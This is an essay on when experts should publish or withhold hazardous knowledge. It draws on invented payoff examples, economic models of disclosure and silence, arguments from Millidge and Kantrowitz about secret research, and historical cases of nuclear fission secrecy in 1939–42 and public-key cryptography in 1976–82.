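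Another reader wrote that Open Philanthropy's research had saved months of duplicated work, and that working alone would often have led to worse conclusions. A second began every new subject with Open Philanthropy's short reviews and notes of conversations with experts, and warned that passing information through personal networks would exclude capable people who did not know whom to ask. A third singled out the reports on biological risk. These are a few enthusiasts on one discussion site, so their comments cannot show how common such benefits are. But Open Philanthropy would not have seen any of the time saved in its own accounts.

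Some invented numbers show how the two points of view come apart.

| Who writes, and on what | Own benefit | Own cost | Benefit to others | Hazard to others | Balance for the writer | Balance for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, safe subject | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +3 | +4 |
| Senior, safe subject | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 | −4 | +6 |
| Senior, hazardous subject | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 | −4 | −2 |
| Junior, hazardous subject | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | +3 | −4 |

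The junior researcher publishes on a safe subject because an article may bring her corrections and a job. The senior researcher already has a job and has a reputation to lose, so publishing on the same subject would be worth −4 to her. She stays silent, even though her article would be worth +6 to everyone in total, including her.

A hazard of 8 to other people lowers the total for the senior's article from +6 to −2, so silence becomes the right choice. The +6 already included her personal cost, so the hazard alone changes the verdict. But she would have stayed silent with or without the hazard, so she is right only by coincidence.

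Her personal cost still counts toward the total. With a hazard of 8, her readers would gain 10 and lose 8, so they would be slightly better off if she spoke, and she cannot truthfully claim that her silence protects them. The hazard and her personal cost together outweigh the benefit of speaking. If she could get the article written at a total cost below 4, she ought to publish it. Her silence would be better for other people only if the hazard were above 10.

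The junior researcher makes the opposite mistake. She gains 3 from publishing whether or not the subject is dangerous, so she publishes the hazardous article too, at a loss of 4 to everyone. Personal incentives can therefore lead inexperienced researchers to release dangerous material while experienced ones hold back harmless material. Encouraging everyone to publish more would not correct both errors.

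In principle, readers could pay the senior researcher to write. On the safe subject, any payment between 4 and 10 would leave both sides better off. But her readers are scattered, and many have not entered the field yet. Newcomers also cannot tell what an unwritten article would be worth to them, because they do not know what it would say.

Experts' silence also harms other experts. Suppose ten senior researchers work on different safe subjects, and each article produces 10 units of benefit, 1 for each of the author's nine colleagues and 1 for newcomers. If all ten write, each receives 9 from her colleagues and loses 4 on her own article, a gain of 5. If only one stays silent, she still receives 9 and loses nothing. Each therefore does best by leaving the writing to the others, but if they all reason this way, nobody writes and they all get nothing.

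One organisation's silence can also make it harder for the next one to be open. Open Philanthropy found that grantees were often surprised or wary when it explained how much it meant to publish about them, and senior staff on both sides spent a lot of time on this. It believed that the same openness would take far less effort if the practice were even moderately common. Any foundation that publishes its reasoning therefore makes the practice a little more familiar, which mostly benefits others.

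### How outsiders become insiders

Even an organisation that gets useful criticism only from insiders has reason not to ignore everyone else, because some of them may become insiders. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* suggested that public work acts as an advertisement. Some people who see it become absorbed and well informed, and some of these get in touch and become the insiders whose private advice the organisation values. Another commenter noted that if everyone keen enough to write privately stops counting as the public, public discussion will look useless almost by definition.

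The first commenter drew a comparison with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that reads about ten thousand applications a year and does not care whom the applicants know. Most venture investors rely on personal referrals and pay little attention to business plans from strangers, so good founders have little reason to send them any. An investor who receives only poor plans through its website might then wrongly conclude that open applications cannot work. Outsiders who do not expect an organisation to listen may likewise not bother to write.

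Karnofsky agreed that some of Open Philanthropy's insiders had arrived by this route, but replied that this justified publishing enough to interest promising people, which is much less than explaining every decision or answering every criticism. He also doubted that a warmer invitation would bring in many new ideas. Open Philanthropy had already published lists of questions and asked for help with them. He considered what he could have contributed if he had stayed in finance and read its work only occasionally, and concluded that people without much context would seldom notice anything new.

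This answer suits a funder that wants critics, since a few dozen may be all it can use, but it does little for the readers who had saved months by relying on detailed reports. An outline may attract a newcomer to a field but will not teach her much of it, so she still needs to know someone who will tell her the rest. Karnofsky's worry about the next generation therefore remains. More promisingly, he remarked elsewhere in the thread that the material most likely to help readers overlaps very little with the riskiest material. If that is true, an expert could leave out the risky part and keep most of the benefit.

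### The expert's time

Another commenter on *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* defended writing less. The commenter argued that by the time people know enough to write something really useful, they could do more good by making better grants or training their staff. The commenter also argued that careful articles draw far fewer readers than dubious ones, and that an expert can send a short email if only a handful of decision-makers need a piece of information. The commenter estimated that about 80 per cent of the useful feedback they had received came from 5 per cent of the people who gave it.

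Lack of time can justify an expert's silence even on a safe subject, but only if the accounting counts the work she would give up to write as a loss to others. Suppose the senior researcher would otherwise have spent the same hours on a project worth 8 to others. Her article on a safe subject then falls from +6 to −2, so she should do the project instead.

The comparison has to include readers' hours, though, which a busy expert overlooks more easily than her own. Karnofsky's two posts took him 70 hours. If 100 newcomers would each have needed 80 hours to work out the same things, they would have spent 8,000 hours without the posts. His silence would then have been justified only if each of his hours were worth more than 114 of theirs. With only five such readers, the figure falls below six, which many senior people could reasonably claim. The commenter who defended writing less had benefited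 greatly from Open Philanthropy's publications but suspected that few others had. The answer depends on the number of such readers, which nobody in the thread knew.

Publishing is hard partly because whoever does it is expected to reply to critics. One commenter said a foundation had privately shared its grant reports, "a treasure trove of useful information", but refused to let the commenter post them. It cited the limited value of broad feedback, the risk to its reputation, and the burden that replies would place on a small staff. The reports already existed, so publishing them would have taken almost no extra writing. Karnofsky handles the expectation of replies by answering selectively and telling people in advance that he will. Critics lose more when the reports never appear than when their objections go unanswered.

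### When fear passes for caution

A writer who has time may still fear being attacked. In her essay *The Sound of Silence*, Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator, describes successful founders who stop writing about their valuable experience because of this fear. People starting their first company lose the most, because they never see the advice. Advice on running a company is seldom dangerous, so these founders can hardly mistake their fear for concern about public safety, but an expert on pandemics or weapons easily can.

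People can have such a fear without much experience to support it. In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Vipul Naik objected that Karnofsky had given no example of publishing harming Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky replied that it had suffered little harm and was trying to avoid perceived risks. He also believed that its public writing had improved its reputation on the whole. His care may have prevented damage, or the danger may have been smaller than he thought, and an organisation that stays careful may never find out which.

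An expert can confuse the two motives without lying. Suppose the senior researcher believes the hazard lies somewhere between 1 and 12. She ought to speak if it is below 6 and keep quiet if it is above. She also knows that speaking would do her more harm than good, whatever the hazard is. If her first estimate is 8, she is relieved and stops there. If it is 3, she checks it again and thinks of more ways somebody might misuse the idea. She therefore examines the unwelcome answer harder than the welcome one. Experience is unlikely to correct her, because if she stays silent and nothing bad happens, she can't tell whether the idea was dangerous or harmless.

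Institutions can be open about having mixed motives for silence. Karnofsky explained in 2016 that even the date, amount and recipient of a grant could be sensitive. Publication might harm a grantee's work by helping opponents anticipate it, expose staff to harassment, or give people a false impression of the organisation's thinking. He at least listed these reasons separately. The third mainly concerns the organisation's reputation, and Karnofsky argued that damage to it could reduce the good that the organisation did in the long run. That is reasonable, but the same argument would make almost any embarrassment to a charitable body a harm to the public.

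An expert can test her own motive for silence by imagining the personal burdens of publishing removed one at a time. If she would gladly publish anonymously, danger was not her main concern, because anonymity would protect her name but leave the hazard unchanged. She can then imagine that someone also offers to interview her and write up the result, which would save most of the time that publishing takes. Danger justifies withholding only the dangerous details, so if she is equally silent about harmless background, she must have another reason.

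The opposite confusion is just as possible. The commenter who defended the expert's time observed that people already publish when they have better things to do, because they want attention and a reputation for cleverness. Someone with that wish may sincerely mistake it for a duty to inform the public, and may settle too quickly on a hazard of 3.

Karnofsky proposed lowering the personal cost of speaking. He tries not to think worse of people for a mistaken public statement unless it misleads others or does tangible harm, and he believes discussion would be easier and more productive if more people did the same. If such tolerance cut the senior researcher's cost from 6 to 1, self-interest would lead her to publish on a safe subject. She would also publish the article with a hazard of 8, whose total value to everyone would now be +3. But she would have the same personal incentive to publish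 an article with a hazard of 12, whose total value would be −1. Fear had happened to prevent that article, so a field that reduces the fear has to judge danger more carefully.

A personal rule of silence can even increase the danger. The post *The true cost of fences* imagines Aaron, an AI safety researcher who refuses to hear hazardous information because he finds keeping secrets exhausting. His colleague Beth badly needs his opinion on an idea she considers hazardous. His rule gives her a reason to persuade herself that the idea is safer than she thought, or to tell him the less alarming parts without proper precautions. Aaron has considered the interesting ideas he will miss, but not the carelessness he encourages in Beth and anyone else who wants his advice. One reader called the argument a massive overgeneralisation, and the post's writer agreed that many such rules are justified. The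 example is hypothetical, and nobody has counted how often this happens.

The writer wants Aaron to reconsider his rule. If he keeps it, the writer advises him to hide his reason or give a false one, so that Beth has no incentive to relabel her idea. That might protect one conversation, but if experts commonly did this, their colleagues could no longer trust any reason they gave for refusing to talk.

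## Theory: judging knowledge that nobody may inspect

The graduate student whose senior colleague would not name the worst threat in their field has to decide why he refused. The colleague may know of a real danger, know nothing, be following a cautious rule that also covers many harmless subjects, or be bluffing. A foundation considering paying for his unpublished work has the same difficulty, with more money at stake.

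Economists have long studied what a buyer should conclude when a seller keeps quiet about his goods, which is a simpler version of this problem.

### Why buyers distrust silence

Suppose every used car has an inspection report with a score from 1 to 10, each score equally likely. Buyers know that every seller has a report, and sellers can hide their reports but not forge them. If all the sellers hid their reports, buyers would assume the average score, 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or better would show theirs. The remaining cars would then average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too, and so on down the scale. In the end, only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their reports, and buyers correctly take a hidden report to mean a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

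*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out the argument. In Milgrom's version, a salesman may report or conceal any fact about his product but may not lie. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any fact the salesman hides is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to detect concealment, as if he could verify the salesman's claim "I have reported everything I know."

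Funders usually doubt a scientist who applies for a grant without showing results, and they are usually right to, because good results would have helped the application. This reasoning is less reliable when the knowledge is dangerous, since the expert with the most important finding may also have the best reason to hide it. A funder who always takes missing results to mean poor results will sometimes reject the people it most needs.

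### When the expert may know nothing

It is also harder to infer anything from silence when the silent person may have nothing to reveal. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings. He argued that managers can do this because investors cannot be sure they have a forecast at all.

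In the car example, suppose that half the sellers never had an inspection and cannot prove it. Buyers will then value a silent seller's car at about 4.6. Inspected sellers with a score of 4 or less will stay silent, and those with a 5 or better will show their reports. Five out of seven silent sellers will have no report to hide. If only one seller in ten lacks a report, buyers will value a silent seller's car at about 2.9, and only sellers with a 1 or 2 will hide their reports.

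Sellers who really have no report get 4.6 for cars worth 5.5 on average, because buyers cannot tell them from sellers who are hiding one. Likewise, listeners may suspect that an expert is holding back even when she truthfully says she knows of no special danger.

*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) extends this kind of model to investors who have private information. Managers still reveal only sufficiently good news, but public information can, contrary to common intuition, lead them to reveal more. The result concerns share prices, so it is at most a hint that experts might also disclose more in fields where more is already public.

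Silence can also mean that the news is extreme in either direction. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe a speaker who dislikes risk and does not know what the audience wants. Their example is a politician deciding whether to publish his tax returns. Some voters want to see a high income, as a sign of success, and others a low one, which would justify the small amount of tax he is known to have paid. If his income is extreme, publishing it will please one group a lot and annoy the other just as much, so silence is safer. People with middling information have less to fear and reveal it. Bond and Zeng cite evidence that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely.

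An expert on a feared technology often faces a divided audience. If she concludes that a threat is far smaller than her colleagues believe, some listeners will be relieved and others will call her complacent. A colleague who thinks the threat is far larger risks being called an alarmist. Both may keep quiet, and a student who takes every silence as a warning will conclude the opposite of what the first expert believes.

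In all these models, the silent person wants to be well thought of or well paid. Someone who keeps quiet to prevent a catastrophe wants instead to stop an attacker from learning anything, and this changes which subjects she should refuse to discuss.

### How silence spreads to harmless topics

Suppose an expert could discuss 100 topics, of which 10 are dangerous. If she refuses to discuss only those 10, her refusals give an attacker a list of the dangerous topics. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made a similar inference when papers on nuclear fission disappeared from Western journals. To hide the list, the expert also has to refuse to discuss some harmless topics.

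If a share *d* of all topics is dangerous and she also withholds a share *h* of the harmless ones, the probability that a topic she refuses to discuss is dangerous is

*P* = *d* / (*d* + *h*(1 − *d*))

With *d* at 10 per cent and *h* at 30 per cent, *P* is 0.27. She now withholds 27 harmless topics along with the 10 dangerous ones. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical attacker who investigates the withheld topics one by one, in random order, until he finds a dangerous one.

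| Harmless topics withheld, out of 90 | Chance that a withheld topic is dangerous | Topics an attacker must try, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 0.27 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 4.6 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 9.2 |

Withholding 27 harmless topics therefore makes the attacker fail between two and three more times on average. That may be worthwhile if each failure takes him a year and a laboratory, but if he can check a topic in an afternoon, the expert has deprived everyone else of 27 subjects and gained almost nothing. Even total silence cannot lower the probability below 10 per cent, because an attacker could have assumed that figure before she said anything.

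The harmless topics that an expert refuses to discuss also have to look as if they might be dangerous, or the refusals will mislead nobody. A virologist therefore has to refuse subjects close to the dangerous ones, which are often the subjects that people working on defences most need to understand.

An attacker can identify dangerous topics more reliably by comparing several experts. Suppose each expert randomly picks 27 harmless topics that she will also refuse to discuss. Two experts will both refuse about 8 of the same ones, and the probability that a topic they both refuse is dangerous rises to 0.55. With three experts it reaches 0.80. To prevent this, all the experts must refuse the same harmless topics, but then a newcomer cannot learn about those topics from any of them. A shared rule that covers a whole category of work has this effect, and some AI organisations have put such rules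 in writing.

Few experts plan their silences this carefully. Most who refuse to discuss a whole area probably do so because it is simpler than judging each question. The effect on outsiders is the same, though, and the student in this example should expect nearly three out of four refusals to concern something harmless. She cannot tell which, and she cannot complain about any one of them without asking the expert to break the rule that hides which of the others are harmless.

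### Claims that nobody can check

People can also bluff about having dangerous knowledge, which makes matters worse. Beren Millidge, who works on AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), joined the field convinced that researchers should keep dangerous ideas secret. By 2023, experience had changed his mind. He thinks such ideas exist, but that people claim to have them far too often, mostly in good faith.

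Millidge's main complaint is that secrecy deprives researchers of feedback. A researcher who keeps an idea secret never hears from critics who would have noticed that it is wrong or was published years ago. She may not search the literature, since she does not intend to pursue the idea. She usually won't test it either, although in machine learning many clever ideas fail and some that sounded foolish have worked very well. She ends up believing that dangerous ideas are easy to find. Several times Millidge heard people speak of ideas that might greatly advance AI, and when they finally told him the ideas, he found that they had reinvented something already published, with mixed evidence that it worked.

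Journals rarely publish failures, which makes this mistake easier to make. Several doctoral students may have tried the obvious approach, failed and moved on, leaving what looks like a gap in the literature.

Status has the same effect. Someone who claims to know a dangerous secret seems clever and responsible, and nobody can show that the claim is exaggerated, because nobody else may see the secret. Inside an organisation, access to secrets can become a mark of rank. Leaders can defend a decision by saying their reasons are too dangerous to share, and a dishonest leader can use the same excuse to isolate staff or threaten a whistleblower.

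Suppose that 5 researchers out of 100 have a truly dangerous idea and say so, and that 15 of the other 95 wrongly claim to have one. Only a quarter of the claims an outsider hears are then true. In most of science, the 15 would learn from their critics and the number of false claims would fall. When ideas are kept secret, nothing brings that number down, and the status attached to secrets may push it up.

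Millidge would accept a claim of danger only if there is strong empirical evidence for it and the idea meets four conditions:

- It advances what AI systems can do by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field.
- It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community does not already more or less know it.
- It has no bearing on safety and would only make AI more capable.

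For example, he thinks that someone who discovers a technique that makes training a hundred times faster should generally keep it quiet.

These conditions would remove many empty claims, and any researcher can check the third in a few days. The second is harder to defend as a general rule. A test at scale needs money and staff, so it spreads the idea to more people and may produce what the researcher fears. In biology, demanding proof that a suspected weapon works would be reckless. The fourth would release any dangerous idea with some use for safety, even if it helped attackers far more. Millidge's evidence comes from his own experience, and he gives no count. People may have shown him their weaker ideas more readily than their most dangerous ones, which would make his sample unrepresentative.

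### Whether one person can hold an important secret

This disagreement stems from another about how science advances. Millidge believes that progress in nearly every field comes from a large number of people building on one another's work. He notes that Albert Einstein was a patent clerk, far from the centre of physics, and could have discovered nothing if a few professors had circulated all the theory of the day privately. He is also dissatisfied with the usual compromise, in which a small trusted group reviews secret ideas, because he expects the group to be overwhelmed with requests and sees no reason why the people who happened to enter a field first should have most of the insights it needs.

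In an online discussion of his argument, one reader answered that a few central ideas produce most of a field's later results, even if thousands of people work those results out. Another offered Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as an example of one person seeing something that others had missed. Some objected that engineers would soon have found practical methods of correcting errors in messages without him. His defender contrasted Shannon, who had no apparent rival close behind him, with the inventors of the transistor, who worried that a university laboratory would beat them to it.

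An outsider can use this comparison without seeing the secret. If many capable people are working on a problem and would profit from solving it, a lone researcher with a secret solution has probably rediscovered something old or made a mistake. Her claim is more believable if hardly anyone has noticed the problem. This test can only make her claim more or less likely, and it works better in fields with many researchers, such as machine learning, than in obscure ones.

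### Paying for work that nobody sees

If some dangerous ideas are real, the people who hold them still need salaries, and somebody has to decide whom to pay. Funding only what outsiders can inspect would leave work on these ideas to governments, the rich, or people who do not care about the danger.

One proposal is to treat such researchers as universities treat professors with tenure. A researcher first publishes enough to prove her ability, and funders then support her without demanding to see everything. The person who proposed this thought it was roughly what had happened with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, whose public work won him support before he turned to work he would not share. Under this proposal, funders may bet that the researcher will do good work in private, but nobody should accept her opinions or follow her instructions because of reasoning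 she has not shown. This restriction would be hard to maintain, because a person whom donors trust with money tends to gain authority over everything else. But it answers the student's immediate question, since she can believe that the senior researcher deserves his grant and still refuse to choose her career based on a hint from him.

A critic in the same discussion accepted the idea of tenure but warned against building plans around somebody's supposed secret. Many people in AI claim to know something that would lead to very powerful systems, and most of them must be wrong. The critic also suggested three ways to give outsiders evidence that a secret is real without revealing it:

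- The researcher can demonstrate what the idea does. This persuades people, but it also tells attackers that the thing is possible, which may be all they need to know.
- A third party can examine the idea and report on it. Outsiders then need to trust only the examiner, though one more person now knows the secret.
- The researcher can publish other work that is impressive in the same way. This exposes nothing, but it proves her ability and leaves open whether the particular secret is worth anything.

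For most claims, an independent examiner seems the best of these options because she can catch the most common error without a laboratory. That error is claiming an idea that is already in print.

### Secret projects and their errors

In *The Weapon of Openness*, Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that secrecy also damages the judgement of insiders, whom this section has so far assumed to understand their own work. Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired a large research laboratory, took his title from a remark by Niels Bohr and wrote about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry. He believed that a democracy gains more from openness than its adversaries gain from reading what it publishes.

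Kantrowitz reasoned that science corrects itself when people try unexpected ideas and eliminate the errors. A new idea seldom wins over a hierarchy from inside, so its inventor usually has to persuade outsiders first, and a secret project has very few outsiders to persuade. He also distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anybody powerful, from *cherished* errors, which powerful people protect for money, politics or prestige. Critics in open science attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the same dispute becomes a political struggle that the stronger side wins, although both sides still talk like scientists. Ambitious projects suffer most because they make more mistakes along the way.

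Kantrowitz's main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The shield could work only if it could tell warheads from decoys, but research on decoys was highly secret, so the public heard rival authorities give opposite accounts of evidence it could not see. Kantrowitz proposed that people with no access to the secret work do separate, open research on the underlying science, so that everyone could argue from the same facts. He did not want to publish decoy designs.

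Kantrowitz found support for this in a complaint by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, that open research by a handful of mathematicians might show other countries that their own codes were weak. He pointed out that the NSA was assuming foreign secret services would miss what a few open researchers could find. If so, the NSA might be missing things too. This is his best argument, because it relies only on what a defender of secrecy had already assumed.

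He also claimed that the damage grows with time. Secrecy conceals waste and helps people advance their careers, and colleagues who see that it works learn to do the same. He explained the success of secret science in the Second World War by arguing that a new organisation, founded in an emergency by people with good habits, can escape the problem for a few years.

This last claim affects how long secrecy should last. Suppose secrecy brings 10 units of benefit a year. If it does a steady 6 units of harm a year, an organisation should keep it up for as long as the benefit lasts. If the harm starts at 2 units and rises by 1 every year, the organisation should end the secrecy after about eight years. If it continued through the eighteenth year, the total harm would exceed the total benefit.

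Kantrowitz offered little evidence that the harm from secrecy grows over time. In a discussion of his essay on the EA Forum, one commenter accepted that secrecy makes errors and corruption more likely but saw no sign of steady decline. The NSA, defence contractors and the Pentagon's research agency had all done secret work for decades, and to the commenter they did not look dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The commenter admitted that bigger budgets might have masked some decay, but thought that people who believe in the decay should have to show it. Others disagreed about how good the NSA was. One put its lead over public cryptography at roughly thirty years, while another offered odds of 15 to 1 against that and thought three years more plausible.

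On the evidence in that exchange, the commenter has the better case about steady decline, though a few surviving agencies are weak evidence too. Agencies that secrecy ruined may have closed, and the public would not hear about the worst failures of those that remain. Private companies also complicate Kantrowitz's argument, because they routinely develop good products in secret. However, they eventually have to sell those products, and the market then exposes their errors. Secrecy may also protect a good idea early on, when a manager in an open agency would refuse a risky pilot project for fear of public embarrassment.

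The claim that secret work keeps more of its errors at any given time still stands without the theory of decline. It applies with some force to a small research field whose senior members voluntarily withhold their reasons. Junior members cannot challenge a mistaken belief they are not allowed to examine, and the field has no customers or wartime deadline to expose the mistake.

### What the insiders lose

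A writer in another online debate argued that private deliberation depends heavily on public information, so insiders are affected too, though they may feel exempt because they can talk frankly among themselves. When trusted friends meet to decide which policies to support, most of the facts and arguments they use come from what other people have published. If everyone holds back in public, the friends are reasoning from incomplete information, however honest they are with one another. The writer compared this to planning from an encyclopedia whose contributors all left out anything that might cause trouble.

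In the earlier example, an expert who works directly on 5 of the 100 topics has to learn the other 95 from colleagues. If the whole field withholds 37 per cent of topics, she misses about 35 of those 95, except where she knows someone who will tell her. She knows more such people than the student does, but she also makes decisions that affect more people.

One participant answered that most of the harm comes from people who mistake filtered discussion for the whole truth. On this view, it would be enough to warn everyone that public discussion leaves things out. He thought, for example, that stopping global warming is worth less if advanced AI is coming, but he was willing never to say so. He feared that many people would respond by refusing to believe in advanced AI, which he considered the more important question.

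A warning of this kind helps readers be less certain, but it does not reveal the missing arguments, so they know that their picture is wrong without knowing in which direction. It also does not help with decisions that a large group must make together, because everyone needs to know the same facts and to know that the others know them.

Governments have met the same problem with official secrets. *Security Classification of Information* lists as one harm of secrecy the wrong decisions people make when relevant facts are kept from them. It suggests that classification may even have affected the American presidential election of 1960. The challenger's party campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and voters could not check the claim against the secret intelligence.

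## Historical cases: what followed silence and speech

The models do not show how long dangerous secrets last, who rediscovers them or what an adversary infers from the silence. Historians can partly answer these questions from five episodes.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–42

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, these might split further atoms, and the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), only two groups at the time were running the experiment that would show whether splitting uranium released more neutrons. They were Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University, which Szilard worked with, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris.

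Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind then. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent. When he raised secrecy with Fermi in 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

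By mid-March both groups had found the neutrons, and German troops had occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still believed science required publication, but he agreed to accept a majority decision, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider pact. Authors would submit papers as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed too, although he doubted the work could be kept secret.

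Joliot refused to keep his results secret. Szilard had written to him in February, but only to say that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy, and none came for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. By the time a proper request arrived, the French had published their first result, and the pact looked to them like the private project of two refugees. They expected somebody to break it, and they feared losing the credit for their discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press release had also led them to believe that an American team had already announced their finding. In early April Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now", and the Columbia group released its papers too.

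The next French paper appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. A British physicist warned his government, and three German scientists wrote to theirs. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their academy of sciences.

One group had overruled everyone else, as in the unilateralist's curse. But Joliot mainly doubted that the others would keep their word, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him. If he was wrong, optimism about the danger was not the only reason, since Fermi and Bohr also thought a bomb unlikely.

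If he had agreed, the pact would probably have delayed the work by some months. Newspapers had already reported fission, and other laboratories could soon have repeated the experiment. Britain would have been slowed as well as Germany, since people in both countries started work because of the same paper. It is hard to say which side would have gained.

Self-censorship succeeded a year later, while America was still neutral. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on reactors, and in April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold his thesis. Szilard recognised that this was a real sacrifice for someone not yet established, and suggested a government fund to compensate young physicists. The government's uranium committee did almost nothing. At one of its meetings an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

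In June two physicists at Berkeley published a finding that was an essential step towards making plutonium, which later went into one of the two bombs dropped on Japan. Louis Turner at Princeton had just withheld a paper on the same route, at Szilard's request. Withholding papers could not keep the route secret when only some physicists knew the reason for it. The Berkeley physicists had not noticed any connection between their work and bombs, so they saw no reason to keep quiet.

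Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, close the gap. Breit had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, and he used that position to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. It expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the scheme covered American fission research, and the government had no part in it. Breit had an official title, which Szilard had lacked, and by then France was falling.

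Weart writes that one withheld measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war if it had been published. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually took Szilard's side. German physicists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

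Later research makes this less likely. According to the historian Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), German army officials knew from another physicist's work that sufficiently pure graphite would work, but judged heavy water more economical. If he is right, they would have learned little from the American figure. By 1942 the army had also concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The silence also misled friends, since British scientists and the French scientists who had escaped to England thought graphite unpromising too.

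In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped make two years earlier. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading Western nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Flerov was right, but Soviet spies had been sending home British documents on the bomb since the previous autumn, so his letter probably did not decide anything. If Breit's committee had let famous physicists keep publishing a few dull papers on fission, Flerov might have noticed nothing, but the spies would still have reported.

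### Cryptography, 1976–82

Until the mid-1970s, a few government agencies held most of the advanced knowledge of codes. In America, the main one was the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1976 two researchers at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. The next year, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a practical system of this kind, called RSA after their initials.

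The NSA feared that foreign governments would learn to write codes it could not break. Hellman had tried to avoid interfering with the agency's work, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid because, as described earlier, a list of forbidden topics is itself informative. He could therefore cooperate only by giving up cryptography.

In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, to warn that its members might break arms-export law by discussing cryptography at open meetings. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the IEEE went ahead with its symposium, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from their universities. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research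 and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

The government also used secrecy orders on patents, a power familiar from wartime. One covered an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, and another covered an invention by Carl Nicolai and his partners. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the army's reviewer had advised against secrecy in Nicolai's case and that the NSA was behind the order. After waiting and making no progress with officials, the inventors took their story to the journal *Science*. The government later lifted both orders, but by then the orders had made the two devices nationally known.

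The agency next tried persuasion. It offered to fund mathematical research that academics had proposed to the National Science Foundation, and it asked researchers to show it papers before publication. Susan Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared this with the restraints on physicists at Los Alamos and on biologists in 1976, and wrote that mathematicians had previously been free of such control. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary scheme. Authors could send manuscripts to the NSA, which might ask for changes, but nobody had to submit a paper or obey a request. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

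Open research continued. In 1982 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, broke a rival public-key system that Hellman had helped to design, and potential users learned to avoid it. Public-key methods now protect online payments and private messages around the world. The NSA's fear also came true in part, because foreign governments and criminals can use the same methods. The amount of intelligence the agency lost as a result is secret, so outsiders can't weigh it against the benefits. A contractor's report for the NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, had argued that weak civilian codes also endanger a country's security when its banks and businesses depend on them. Legal conflicts lasted for years. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes disputes over review clauses in research contracts and over export rules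 that could make speaking to a foreigner at a conference count as an export.

This case is unusual because we can see roughly what happened when the same discoveries were kept secret. James Ellis at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had worked out the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997 and made little use of them. The secrecy delayed RSA by about four years, until outsiders discovered it independently. If the Stanford and MIT researchers had also kept quiet, somebody else would probably have published before long.

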